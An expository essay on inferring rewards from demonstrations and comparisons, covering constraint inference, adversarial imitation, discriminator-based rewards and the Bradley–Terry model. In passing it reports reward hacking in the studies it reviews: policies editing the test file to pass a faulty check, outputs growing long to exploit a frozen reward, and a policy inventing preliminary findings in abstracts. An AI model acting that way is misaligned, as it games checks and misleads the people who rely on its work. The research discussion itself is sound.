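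Suppose the shortcut has a reward of 3 and the detour a reward of 1, with β = 1. If the demonstrator were free to take either, they would take the detour only 12% of the time. If the shortcut is forbidden, they take the detour every time. Three detours in a row are therefore about 590 times as likely if the shortcut is forbidden. Somebody who initially gave a 10% chance that it was forbidden should now be 98.5% sure.

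Scobee and Sastry's algorithm applies this reasoning to a long list of possible constraints. Forbidding something that no demonstration contains always makes the demonstrations more probable, because its probability moves to the remaining options. The algorithm adds the constraint that removes the most probability, then the next, and stops when the gain becomes small. Without a stopping rule, it would forbid everything the demonstrator hadn't done. This is the size principle again, with the same tendency to produce over-specific concepts.

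The inference fails if the demonstrator didn't know about the shortcut, because they would then take the detour every time, even if the shortcut was allowed. Suppose we start with a 10% chance of "forbidden", 10% of "allowed, but the demonstrator doesn't know about it" and 80% of "allowed, and the demonstrator knows". After three detours, the last possibility falls below 1% and the other two rise to just under 50% each. Those two will stay tied however many more detours we see, because the demonstrator would behave the same way under both. A learner that leaves out the possibility of ignorance will become almost certain that the shortcut is forbidden.

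This could easily happen with language models. A contractor who explains a sum by a long method may never have learned the short one, and a reward model trained with the short one as a presumed negative will score it lower. The problem should get worse as policies become more capable, because they will produce more good answers that no demonstrator would have thought of.

A wrong assumption about the ordinary reward causes a similar error. If the shortcut has stairs and the demonstrator has a bad knee, they take the detour because they prefer it, not because the shortcut is forbidden.

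One remedy is to have people judge demonstrations that violate the constraints. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, also assume that the ordinary reward is known, but their demonstrations vary in quality and a person sorts them into groups. In one environment, a point moves towards a goal past two forbidden regions, with penalties of 10 and 100, and the groups are good, bad and very bad. The learner no longer has to guess why nobody entered a region, because some demonstrations enter it and a person has ranked them below the others.

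### Separating wants from mistakes

The exponential formula assumes that people make mistakes at random, and that bad mistakes are rarer than small ones. But people also make systematic mistakes. A contractor who always writes too much may like long answers, or may find it hard to be brief. We might hope that a learner could infer both the mistakes and the reward by looking for the simplest explanation of everything a person does.

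Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this won't work. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. Suppose we know exactly what a contractor would do in every possible situation. We could say that the contractor is perfectly rational and that the reward is 1 for doing what they in fact do and 0 for anything else. We could also reverse the sign of that reward and say that the contractor always does the worst thing possible. Or we could say that they want nothing and act out of pure habit. All of these fit perfectly. (The exponential formula has a similar gap. Changing the sign of both r and β leaves every choice probability unchanged, and we only rule this out by assuming that β is positive.)

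These explanations are absurd but simple, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that implements each one. Each needs a program that generates the contractor's behaviour, plus a few extra lines. The correct explanation also has to generate that behaviour, so its program can be at most a few lines shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is probably longer, because it has to specify separately what the contractor wants and how they go wrong, which a plain description of their behaviour does not.

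The choice of explanation makes no difference to a policy that only imitates the contractor, but it matters once a developer optimises the inferred reward with something better than a human planner. Optimising the "perfectly rational" reward then reproduces the contractor's answers, including the mistakes. Optimising the reversed reward produces a policy that avoids everything the contractor does, and the zero reward provides no guidance.

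One possible reply is that "a few extra lines" may not be negligible, and that the result depends on the programming language. In a language with a good model of human psychology built in, the sensible explanation could be the shortest. That's true, but whoever designed the language would have supplied the assumption that the learner was supposed to discover.

People can also tell us what they want, but speech is a kind of behaviour, so we can't learn anything from their statements without some assumption about how those statements relate to their wants. Pairwise comparisons need such an assumption too, because a labeller who picks the longer of two answers may prefer it or may have been fooled by it.

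A third objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists also divide their explanations into two parts, laws and initial conditions, and one could presumably construct silly divisions there too, but few people conclude that we can't know the laws of physics. I think this is a good reason not to conclude from the result that human values are unknowable. But the objection doesn't give us a way to choose between two divisions that agree about everything a person would ever do.

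The most useful reply accepts the theorem and adds assumptions beyond simplicity, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend. We can assume that people usually prefer what they choose, or that certain known biases are mistakes rather than values. Even weak assumptions rule out the absurd explanations, but they help much less with the wordy contractor, where both explanations are reasonable and a developer has to decide which to believe.

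### Matching the demonstrator without finding the reward

If the goal is a policy that answers as well as the demonstrator, we may not need the reward. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study what a learner must assume to reach this goal. In the simplest version of the problem, each answer is either right or wrong and the demonstrator always gives a right one.

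The usual approach assumes that the demonstrator belongs to a limited class of possible demonstrators. Supervised fine-tuning is one example, in which a policy is trained to make the demonstrations as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). This works well if the class is small enough and contains the real demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues propose limiting the class of possible rewards instead, and allowing the demonstrator to choose among correct answers in any way.

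When the demonstrator is always right, assuming a short list of possible rewards is weaker than assuming a short list of possible demonstrators. Suppose there are ten prompts with three right answers each. There is one reward to learn, but there are 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, possible demonstrators, even if we only count those who choose evenly among some of the right answers to each prompt. If we allow uneven choices, there are infinitely many. Conversely, we can turn any list of demonstrators into a list of rewards that is at most as long, by replacing each demonstrator with a reward that accepts exactly the answers they might give.

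Maximum likelihood can fail under the weaker assumption. One of Joshi and colleagues' counterexamples has a single prompt and two candidate rules. Suppose, for illustration, that the first rule accepts 100 answers, the second accepts 101, and they share only one. The second rule is correct, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer.

The learner assumes that demonstrators choose evenly among right answers. Each demonstration therefore has a probability of 1/100 under the first rule and 1/101 under the second, so the learner favours the first rule. After 1,000 demonstrations, the data are about 21,000 times as probable under the first rule as under the second, and more data would make the learner still more confident in the first rule, even though it is wrong. The learner then picks at random from the first rule's 100 answers and is right 1% of the time, although it would have been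 right every time if it had copied the demonstrator.

This learner fails because it has to spread probability evenly, which an ordinary language model doesn't. But dropping that restriction creates a different problem, as the other counterexample shows. There, the possible answers to every prompt are 0 and 1. The correct rule accepts only 0, and the other rule accepts both. All demonstrations are 0s, so they never contradict the broader rule. If the learner can choose any policy whose answers are all acceptable under one of the rules, one policy that maximises the likelihood of the data answers 0 on every prompt it has seen and 1 on every other prompt. With 100 demonstrations spread over 10,000 equally likely prompts, that policy is right at most 1% of the time.

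A real network would almost certainly learn to output 0 everywhere, which fits the data just as well. The counterexample shows only that maximum likelihood doesn't guarantee this result, so it must come from something else, such as the network's tendency to generalise smoothly.

Joshi and colleagues' own learner gives each candidate reward a weight, starting at 1. For each new prompt it proceeds as follows:

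1. It gives the answer that has the most total weight behind it, counting every rule that accepts the answer.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer, but never finds out whether its own was right.
3. It sets the weight of any rule that rejects the demonstration to zero.
4. It doubles the weight of any rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer, and leaves the other weights alone.

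Suppose three rules accept only answer P and two accept only answer Q, and each rule has weight 1. The learner gives P. If the demonstration is Q, the weights of the first three rules drop to zero and those of the other two double, so the total weight falls from 5 to 4. The total can never rise, because the learner always picks the answer whose rules have the greatest total weight, so it removes at least as much weight as it adds.

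This limits the number of mistakes. The correct rule never drops to zero, and it doubles every time the learner gives a wrong answer. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the total, and the total started at the number of rules, |R|. So

M ≤ log₂ |R|.

With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however long it runs. A learner that takes a majority vote among the surviving rules could make around half a million mistakes on an unfavourable list.

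To train on a fixed dataset, Joshi and colleagues run this procedure through the data once, then answer each new prompt as the learner would have at a randomly chosen point in the run. The learner needs on the order of log |R| / ε demonstrations to get within ε of a perfect demonstrator. If the demonstrator is imperfect, the learner can still compete with them but may need on the order of log |R| / ε² demonstrations.

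These guarantees are theoretical. Joshi and colleagues suggest thinking of log |R| as the number of parameters in the reward model, at up to 32 bits each, so the bound for a model with a billion parameters is in the billions of demonstrations. A direct implementation would also have to store a weight for every possible setting of the parameters, which is impossible. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to build a practical version.

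The learner also never has to identify the reward. It answers correctly from the first prompt in both counterexamples, because each has an answer that both rules accept. In the Berlin Wall question, all five rules accept B, so the learner starts by giving B, which is right. Once it has also seen A, only "accurate", "accurate or long" and "anything" remain, each with a weight of 1, and the learner will keep answering correctly without ever finding out which of these rules is correct.

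If a developer used those weights as a reward model, A and B would each score 3, C would score 2 and D would score 1. C, a long paragraph with the wrong year, would score two thirds as much as a right answer, and more demonstrations would never lower its score. Joshi and colleagues do not claim that the weights can be used to judge answers. They distinguish their method from inverse reinforcement learning for this reason, and acknowledge that recovering a good reward model from demonstrations may be impossible without some other type of feedback.

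## Rewards trained to tell demonstrations from the model's own outputs

Under Joshi and colleagues' method, no number of demonstrations can lower the score of C, the long wrong answer. Adversarial imitation trains a reward model to tell demonstrations apart from the policy's own outputs, so those outputs provide the evidence against wrong answers. If the policy often gives C and the contractors never do, C's score falls, even though nobody has judged C.

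Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the method in 2016 for simulated robots, adapting an idea that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had used to generate images. For a language model it works as a loop:

1. Sample the policy's own answers to prompts that have demonstrations.
2. Label the demonstrations 1 and the policy's answers 0.
3. Fit a classifier, known as the discriminator, to predict these labels. Its output D(x, y) is the estimated probability that answer y to prompt x is a demonstration.
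4. Train the policy for a while with D, or its logarithm, as the reward, usually with a KL penalty.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

The policy's answers in step 2 are presumed negatives, and they push rewards down in the same way as the exponential model of a demonstrator. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) derives this connection by looking for the reward whose best KL-penalised policy would make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Each update raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of answers sampled from that policy.

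### What the best discriminator computes

Consider one prompt and one possible answer y. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the discriminator tries to make the following quantity as large as possible, summed over all answers:

p_demo(y) log D(y) + p_policy(y) log(1 − D(y))

Here p_demo and p_policy are the probabilities that a demonstrator and the policy give the answer. Setting the derivative with respect to D(y) to zero gives p_demo(y) / D(y) = p_policy(y) / (1 − D(y)), and so

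D(y) = p_demo(y) / (p_demo(y) + p_policy(y)).

The score therefore depends only on how often demonstrators give an answer compared with how often the policy does. The answer's quality affects the score only through the demonstrators' choices.

Suppose contractors answer the Berlin Wall question with A, the short right answer, 20% of the time and B, the long right answer, 80% of the time. The table shows the best discriminator's scores against three policies.

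| Answer | Demonstrators | First policy | Score against first policy | Score if the policy always gives B | Score if the policy matches the demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, short | 20% | 40% | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B: accurate, long | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| C: inaccurate, long | 0% | 40% | 0 | undetermined | undetermined |

A scores only 0.33 against the first policy, even though it is right, because the policy already gives A more often than the contractors do. A policy that simply maximised these scores would give B every time. Refitting the discriminator would then lower B's score to 0.44 and raise A's to 1, pushing the policy back towards A. If the steps are small enough, the policy can settle on the contractors' mix of answers.

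At that point A and B both score 0.5, and the reward no longer pushes the policy to change. The policy should stop there, but the final discriminator is poor at scoring responses. Neither the contractors nor the policy now gives C, so the formula for its score becomes 0/0. The score C actually gets depends on how the classifier generalises and on whether the developer has kept old samples in the training data. Keeping the first discriminator instead would preserve C's score of 0, but also A's undeserved score of 0.33.

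### Incidental differences

The formula also doesn't account for why the demonstrators and the policy differ. If every contractor types curly quotation marks and the policy produces straight ones, a discriminator can separate the two sets perfectly by punctuation alone. Using the year as well would not improve its accuracy, and the policy gets a reward for curly quotation marks.

Repeating the loop should help, because punctuation no longer distinguishes demonstrations from the policy's outputs once the policy has copied it. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) suggest that this repetition can act as a curriculum, forcing the discriminator to move from superficial differences to deeper ones. But the discriminator can also get stuck on a superficial difference that the policy keeps overcorrecting.

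In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories. When their discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter during training. They then had another language model describe each story's plot, style and tone, and showed the discriminator only these descriptions. Training became steadier, and a separate model that judged quality gave the stories higher scores. Rewards trained on comparisons can also favour length, but a discriminator can learn to rely on length even if nobody prefers long answers, as long as the demonstrations differ in length from what the policy currently writes.

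### When the policy's own answers are good

In the table, 60% of the first policy's answers were correct but still had the label 0. The share of such answers grows as the policy improves, so the labels become a worse guide to quality.

Positive-unlabelled learning offers a correction. It treats the policy's answers as an unlabelled mixture of good and bad, and needs to know the class prior α, which here is the share of good answers in the mixture. Let ℓ⁺ be the classifier's loss on an answer if the correct label is "good", and ℓ⁻ its loss on the same answer if the correct label is "bad". The average loss we would like to minimise is

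α E_good[ℓ⁺] + (1 − α) E_bad[ℓ⁻]

where E means an average over answers of the given kind. We have no labelled bad answers with which to compute the second term. But the policy's answers are a blend of both kinds, so

E_policy[ℓ⁻] = α E_good[ℓ⁻] + (1 − α) E_bad[ℓ⁻].

We can rearrange this to get the missing term, and use the demonstrations as our sample of good answers:

risk = α E_demo[ℓ⁺] + ( E_policy[ℓ⁻] − α E_demo[ℓ⁻] ).

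The part in brackets estimates the average loss on bad answers. This estimate can be negative even though the true average loss can't, and a flexible network can drive it far below zero by memorising the demonstrations. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues therefore proposed a non-negative variant in 2017, which replaces the bracket with zero whenever it is negative.

We can see what this changes by comparing two classifiers that both accept every demonstration. The first also accepts the policy's good answers and rejects its bad ones, as we want. The second uses the quotation marks to identify and reject everything the policy wrote. Suppose α is 0.6 and each wrong label adds a loss of 1.

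| Classifier | Ordinary loss on the policy's answers | Corrected estimate | Non-negative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the policy's good answers | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everything the policy wrote | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

The ordinary loss is lower for the second classifier. The simple correction also scores it lower, giving it an impossible negative value. The non-negative variant gives both classifiers the same score, so the discriminator no longer lowers its loss by using incidental differences, though it can still use them.

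The correction has two requirements that are hard to meet. First, it needs the value of α, which a developer can't determine from demonstrations. The developer could estimate it by asking people to judge a sample of the policy's answers, but would have to repeat this as the policy changed, and the judgments would already supply real negative examples. Second, the demonstrations must resemble the policy's good answers. With unlimited data, the best corrected score is α p_demo / p_policy, capped at 1. For A in the earlier table this is 0.3, so the short right answer still gets a low score because contractors seldom write one.

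The corrected and uncorrected scores both depend only on the ratio of p_demo to p_policy, so in this ideal case the correction can't reverse the order of any two answers. It does change the scores themselves. Once the policy gives only good answers, in the same proportions as the contractors, good answers score 1 instead of 0.5.

Xu and Denil applied the idea to robots in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019). They argued that an ordinary discriminator learns too easily to tell the robot from the expert, and then gives the robot low rewards whatever it does. They reported large improvements from the correction.

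*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) uses it for robots that follow spoken-style instructions, but the unlabelled examples don't come from the policy. The researchers take successful demonstrations and swap in an instruction or a movement from elsewhere in the dataset, which gives them negatives without collecting new data. When they swap both, the new movement may happen to suit the new instruction, so they treat these examples as unlabelled. A second discriminator compares the policy's movements with the expert's and still treats all the policy's movements as negatives.

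On a simulated benchmark that changes the objects, their positions, the wording or the task, the full method succeeded in 65% of trials on average, compared with 58% for plain imitation. The unlabelled examples contributed little to this gain, since adding them to an otherwise identical version of the method changed its average across the 16 test conditions from 64.1% to 63.7%. The experiment is therefore decent evidence for training with a learned reward, but only weak evidence for the positive-unlabelled correction.

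### A reward with eight inputs

Another way to deal with incidental differences is to limit the data the discriminator is trained on. Sun and van der Schaar took an early step in this direction for language models with *Inverse-RLignment* (2024). They compared a model's outputs before and after supervised fine-tuning, and left out the demonstrations. Because both sets come from nearly the same model, they have fewer incidental differences, but the discriminator can only learn what fine-tuning has already taught the model. Sun and van der Schaar fitted the discriminator once, used it to choose the best of several answers, and left the full loop to later work.

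Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) introduce PARED in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. The method uses the demonstrations but reduces every answer to eight numbers before passing it to the discriminator. Two are helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, Gemma 3 27B. Five are the proportions of automatically derived topics, and the last is the answer's length. The discriminator, D, is a logistic regression on these eight features, their squares and their products, so a developer can read its coefficients to see what it rewards. The reward is log D.

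The demonstrations came from a model, GPT-5.1, despite the paper's title. It answered each of 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child, which gave 4,000 demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues fitted a separate discriminator for each audience.

They first checked whether the discriminators could tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen output of the other model. On held-out prompts, the AUC was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

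They then used the same scores to choose the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each chosen answer with another of the 16 picked at random. Excluding ties, the chosen answer won only 54.1% of the time for adults and 62.7% for children. The 95% interval for adults ran from 48.8% to 59.3%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much. But the two tests also measure different abilities, since the first compares answers from two models and the second compares answers from one. In a control experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one with neutral instructions. The AUC for both audiences together dropped from 0.875 to 0.676. Some of this drop may reflect a real difference in quality between the models, because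 GPT-5.1 is the stronger one, but much of what the discriminators had learned was evidently how to tell which model wrote an answer.

PARED looked better as a reward for training. The next table shows how often several versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, beat the original in Gemini's judgement, again excluding ties. Each method started from either the original model or a version already trained with SFT on the 4,000 demonstrations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Here the preferred answer in each pair was a demonstration and the rejected one was the policy's own, so DPO also relied on presumed negatives.

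| Training method | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 79.0% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

SFT followed by PARED did best, at 85.8%. Its 95% interval (83.0% to 88.2%) overlaps the one for SFT followed by DPO (78.9% to 84.7%), and the team didn't compare the two directly. The improvement over SFT alone is clearer, and it suggests that demonstrations can still provide a useful training signal after a model has learned to imitate them.

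Two of PARED's eight features already contain a language model's ratings of how helpful and harmless an answer is. Starting from the original model, rewarding those ratings directly (third row of the table) worked as well as PARED, without using the demonstrations. Starting after SFT, the direct reward made the policy worse, while PARED made it better. But that order reversed on a second model, Gemma 3 4B, where the direct reward reached 75.9% after SFT and PARED 61.8%, so the results don't make a good argument for learning from demonstrations how to weigh the features.

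### What happens without refitting

PARED normally refits its discriminator throughout training. Wiliński and colleagues also tried fitting it once and then freezing it, starting from the SFT model. With the frozen discriminator, the policy's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532.

The AUC fell to 0.076, which means that the frozen reward scored the policy's answers above the expert demonstrations more than nine times out of ten. But Gemini preferred the policy to the original model only 58.1% of the time, down from 79.0% before this training began.

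The coefficients show how this could happen. Both frozen discriminators gave length a positive weight, presumably because longer answers had helped to identify demonstrations in the initial data. They kept rewarding length even after the policy's answers had grown longer than the average demonstration, when added length made the answers less like demonstrations.

Refitting the discriminator corrected this, because when the policy wrote too much, the next discriminator could learn that excessive length was a sign of the policy. The average length stayed near 648 tokens and the AUC near 0.54. When the team removed length from the features, the frozen and refitted versions did almost equally well, at 83.7% and 84.6%. Refitting therefore mattered mainly because this reward had a feature that the policy could exploit. A developer who has identified that feature can remove it instead of refitting.

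It is less clear why the refitted version produced better answers. Adversarial imitation should bring the policy closer to the demonstrations, but when PARED training followed SFT, the measured distance between their features roughly tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236. Gemini still judged the new answers better. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may reflect their single model judge's bias toward certain styles or lengths. They also note that they didn't test the method with human demonstrations and that their intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

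### Language models as discriminators

Three other recent methods use a language model as the discriminator, or critic, so it can read the answer itself instead of relying on a few numbers chosen in advance. They differ in the data they need and in the critic's task.

| Method | Data | What the critic reads | What the critic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARO (Cai and colleagues) | Questions and expert answers | The expert's answer and the policy's, side by side | Which one is the expert's, or a tie, after some written reasoning |
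| RAL (Bou and colleagues) | Questions and reference answers | One answer | The probability that it is a reference answer |
| VARL (Damani and colleagues) | Questions, demonstrations and a program that checks answers | One answer, or a description of it | The probability that it is a demonstration, which counts only if the answer passes the check |

Cai and colleagues chose side-by-side comparison because a critic that sees one answer at a time ends up guessing once the policy is as good as the experts, which makes the reward noisy. In RARO, the critic can also declare a tie, which earns both it and the policy a partial reward. On a set of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RARO got 41.3% right. It got 38.6% without the tie option and 36.9% with a critic that read single answers. These differences are only modestly larger than the sampling error of about 1.9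 points on each figure.

(RARO's pairs look like the comparisons used in RLHF, but they carry no human preference. The critic earns its reward for picking out the expert's answer, whether or not that answer is the better one.)

RARO also produced a critic that could choose between the policy's own answers. Cai and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each problem and used the critic to pick one in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. This is better evidence of a usable judge than a high AUC, because all 16 answers came from the same model. Without the tournament, training with a program that checks the answers still gave higher accuracy than RARO, at 50.9% against 41.3%.

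Bou and colleagues report that reference answers alone can close this gap, even though their critic evaluates one answer at a time. They kept the critic separate from the policy, which let them make the critic much larger. The table compares RAL, using the largest critic they list for each task, with training on an exact check and with SFT on the reference answers.

| Task | RAL | Exact check | SFT |
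|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 94.9% | 93.8% | 0.5% |
| Writing code that reaches a target number | 87.8% | 85.8% | 44.9% |
| Working out a molecule's formula | 81.6% | 67.9% | 94.5% |

SFT fails at multiplication because the references contain only the final product, so the model learns nothing about how to work it out. In RAL, the policy reasons before it answers, and the critic sees only the answer. On the chemistry task, SFT was clearly better than RAL. The comparison with the exact check somewhat favours RAL, because Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer.

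Multiplication suits this method very well. Each problem has only one right answer, so p_demo is 1 for that answer and 0 for every other. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the ideal score is 1/1.9, or 0.53, for the right answer and 0 for any wrong one. Among the presumed negatives, only wrong answers can get a low score, and the signal doesn't fade while the policy still makes mistakes. A product of two numbers also leaves no room for a distinctive writing style. A request for advice has many good answers and leaves plenty of room for style, so success at multiplication is weak evidence of how well RAL would learn what makes advice helpful.

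The critic must also be able to recognise a wrong product. When Bou and colleagues varied the critic's size but kept the policy the same, larger critics generally gave better rewards. On the coding task, the result was 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic and 87.8% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

Critic size may help explain why Damani and colleagues got a different result on a version of the same coding task. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model using only the discriminator's reward, its accuracy hardly improved. Their discriminator started as a copy of the policy, and they used different models and demonstrations, so we can't isolate the cause by comparing the two studies. Similarly, when they trained a model to fix bugs using only the discriminator's reward, it learned to make small edits, as people do, but didn't fix more programs. Damani and colleagues think style is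 easier to learn from demonstrations because it is visible in the text, whereas correctness is only implied.

VARL therefore uses the checking program to test correctness and multiplies the result by the discriminator's score. On bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% while the edits stayed small. Training with the test result alone also fixed more bugs, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs.

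The combination can also help when the checking program is faulty. In the coding task, a model can pass by editing the test file and ignoring the problem. Models trained with SFT and then on the faulty check did this more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty, compared with 1% for VARL. Once the policy cheats often, the discriminator can use cheating to recognise its outputs, and it lowers their reward. But this protection depends on the demonstrations. A tenth of them also cheated, so a policy that matched them perfectly would have cheated 10% of the time.

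For open-ended writing, no program can check the answers. Bou and colleagues compared a refitted critic with a frozen one, Claude Haiku 4.5, by training a policy with each to write abstracts like those in a collection of biomedical papers. They told the frozen critic which field the real abstracts came from and showed it one beside each generated abstract. The reward from this critic kept rising, but 125 of the policy's last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With the refitted critic, which was given only the examples, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their subjects stayed varied.

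In the last experiment, the policy wrote an abstract from the title of a real grant proposal. People who held or were working towards a biomedical PhD then compared it with the real abstract and judged which one a model had written. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 44% when the abstracts came from the same model before this training. Five language models given the same task chose wrongly 35% of the time, so the imitation was still far from perfect.

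The policy was given only the title of the research. Its later abstracts based their hypotheses on preliminary findings, as real proposals do, so it must have invented those findings. A discriminator given only a title and an abstract cannot check whether the work took place, so it can reward a convincing invention as highly as a true report.

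## What pairwise comparisons determine

A discriminator lowers an answer's score because the policy wrote it, whether or not the answer is flawed. A pairwise comparison does give evidence against the rejected answer, but only relative to the preferred one. A reward model has to convert that comparison into a separate score for each answer.

### From choices to a loss

The standard method comes from ranking players in tournaments. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929, with a later formal treatment by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Every player i has a strength sᵢ, and the chance of beating player j is i's share of their combined strength:

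P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four.

To apply this to answers, we let the reward be the logarithm of the strength, so that s = eʳ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the winner's strength then gives

P(B beats C) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(C))) = σ( r(B) − r(C) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

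Training looks for the scores that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of one such factor per comparison. Maximising a product is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms, so each comparison contributes a loss of

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ).

This loss is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen answer is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it is behind by 2.

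Suppose 100 people compare B, the long right answer about the Berlin Wall, with C, the long wrong one, and 88 of them prefer B. If Δ is the gap r(B) − r(C), the total loss is

−88 log σ(Δ) − 12 log(1 − σ(Δ)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(Δ) = 0.88, so Δ = log(0.88 / 0.12), which is about 2. Scores of 2 for B and 0 for C have this gap, but so do 1 and −1, or −3 and −5. All three pairs have the same loss.

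### The constants that stay free

We can prove exactly how much freedom the comparisons leave. Let r and r′ be two reward functions that predict the same probability for every pair that people compared. Because σ always increases, equal probabilities mean equal gaps. So for any compared pair y₁ and y₂,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

and rearranging gives

r′(x, y₁) − r(x, y₁) = r′(x, y₂) − r(x, y₂).

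Switching from r to r′ therefore shifts both scores by the same amount. If people also compared y₂ with y₃, then y₃'s score shifts by that amount too, and so on along any chain of comparisons. Conversely, adding the same constant to the scores of all answers connected by such chains changes none of the compared gaps. Each connected group therefore has exactly one free constant. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, no chain links different prompts, so every prompt has at least one free constant of its own.

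Even for a single prompt, pairwise comparisons don't determine how two responses score relative to each other unless a chain of comparisons connects them. Suppose people compare B with C and A with D, and nothing else. The labels might show that B beats C by 2 and that A beats D by 1, but A could still score far above or far below C. If A is a short right answer and C is a long wrong one, the labels don't determine which is better. Comparing A with C would settle it.

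The InstructGPT rankings avoid this problem within each prompt, because a ranking connects all the outputs for that prompt. But *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) states that people typically compare each response only once. A dataset of 10,000 such pairs has 20,000 responses and 10,000 free constants, one per pair.

A reward model computes every score from the text with one network rather than storing a separate score for each answer, so it can score answers nobody has compared. Its scores include some constant for each prompt, but the labels don't determine that constant. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as whether the question is about medicine, has the same value for both answers and cancels out of the gap between their scores, so the labels don't determine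 its weight. A feature of the answer, such as whether its facts are right, doesn't cancel, and a weight learned on one prompt carries over to others.

According to *ResponseRank* (2025), scores are only comparable between items whose features are linked by similar training comparisons. If labellers compare code with code and essays with essays, but never code with essays, the data give no basis for comparing an essay's score with a program's.

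One way to determine the constants would be to ask people to compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model allows this, and in their experiments such comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons between answers to the same prompt. However, their annotator was an existing reward model, which scores all answers on one scale, whereas a person might not know whether a good answer about the Berlin Wall is better than a mediocre poem.

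### When the constants matter

The constants make no difference to a developer who only wants the best of several answers to one prompt. B beats C under all three pairs of scores above. The constants also don't change which policy is best in reinforcement learning, because adding c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x changes the average reward by the same amount whatever the policy does. This holds with or without a KL penalty, and even if one network has to answer every prompt.

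They start to matter when somebody compares a score with a fixed number, for example when a developer keeps only the answers in a dataset that score at least 0.

| Score of B | Score of C | Answers the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | B and C |
| 1 | −1 | B only |
| −3 | −5 | Neither |

The labels fit all three rows equally well, so they give the developer no reason to prefer one outcome. The same problem affects a system that refuses to answer when no candidate scores highly enough, or that passes a prompt to a person when the best score is low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step to convert scores into probabilities for such uses. That step needs another kind of data, such as labels that mark single answers as acceptable or not. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores until demonstrations averaged 0, but this sets one constant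 for the whole dataset rather than one for each prompt.

Refusals are easier to handle if they are among the answers people compare. If most people prefer a polite refusal to both B and C, it will score higher than either, and the system can choose it like any other answer, without a threshold.

Developers may also want to trade off goals such as helpfulness and safety, using a separate reward model trained on comparisons for each. If a developer adds the two scores, the constants still cancel within each prompt. But a rule such as "give the most helpful answer with a safety score of at least 0" depends on the constants in the safety model. Adding the scores also treats a gap of 2 in helpfulness as equal to a gap of 2 in safety, even though all the two gaps have in common is that 88% of people would prefer the higher-scoring answer in each case.

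*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a single set of comparisons could reveal several goals at once. People can label two options as incomparable when each is better on a different goal, for example when one way of driving is faster and the other is safer. In the paper's model, the probability of each label depends on the sum of the differences between the options across all the goals and on how widely those differences are spread.

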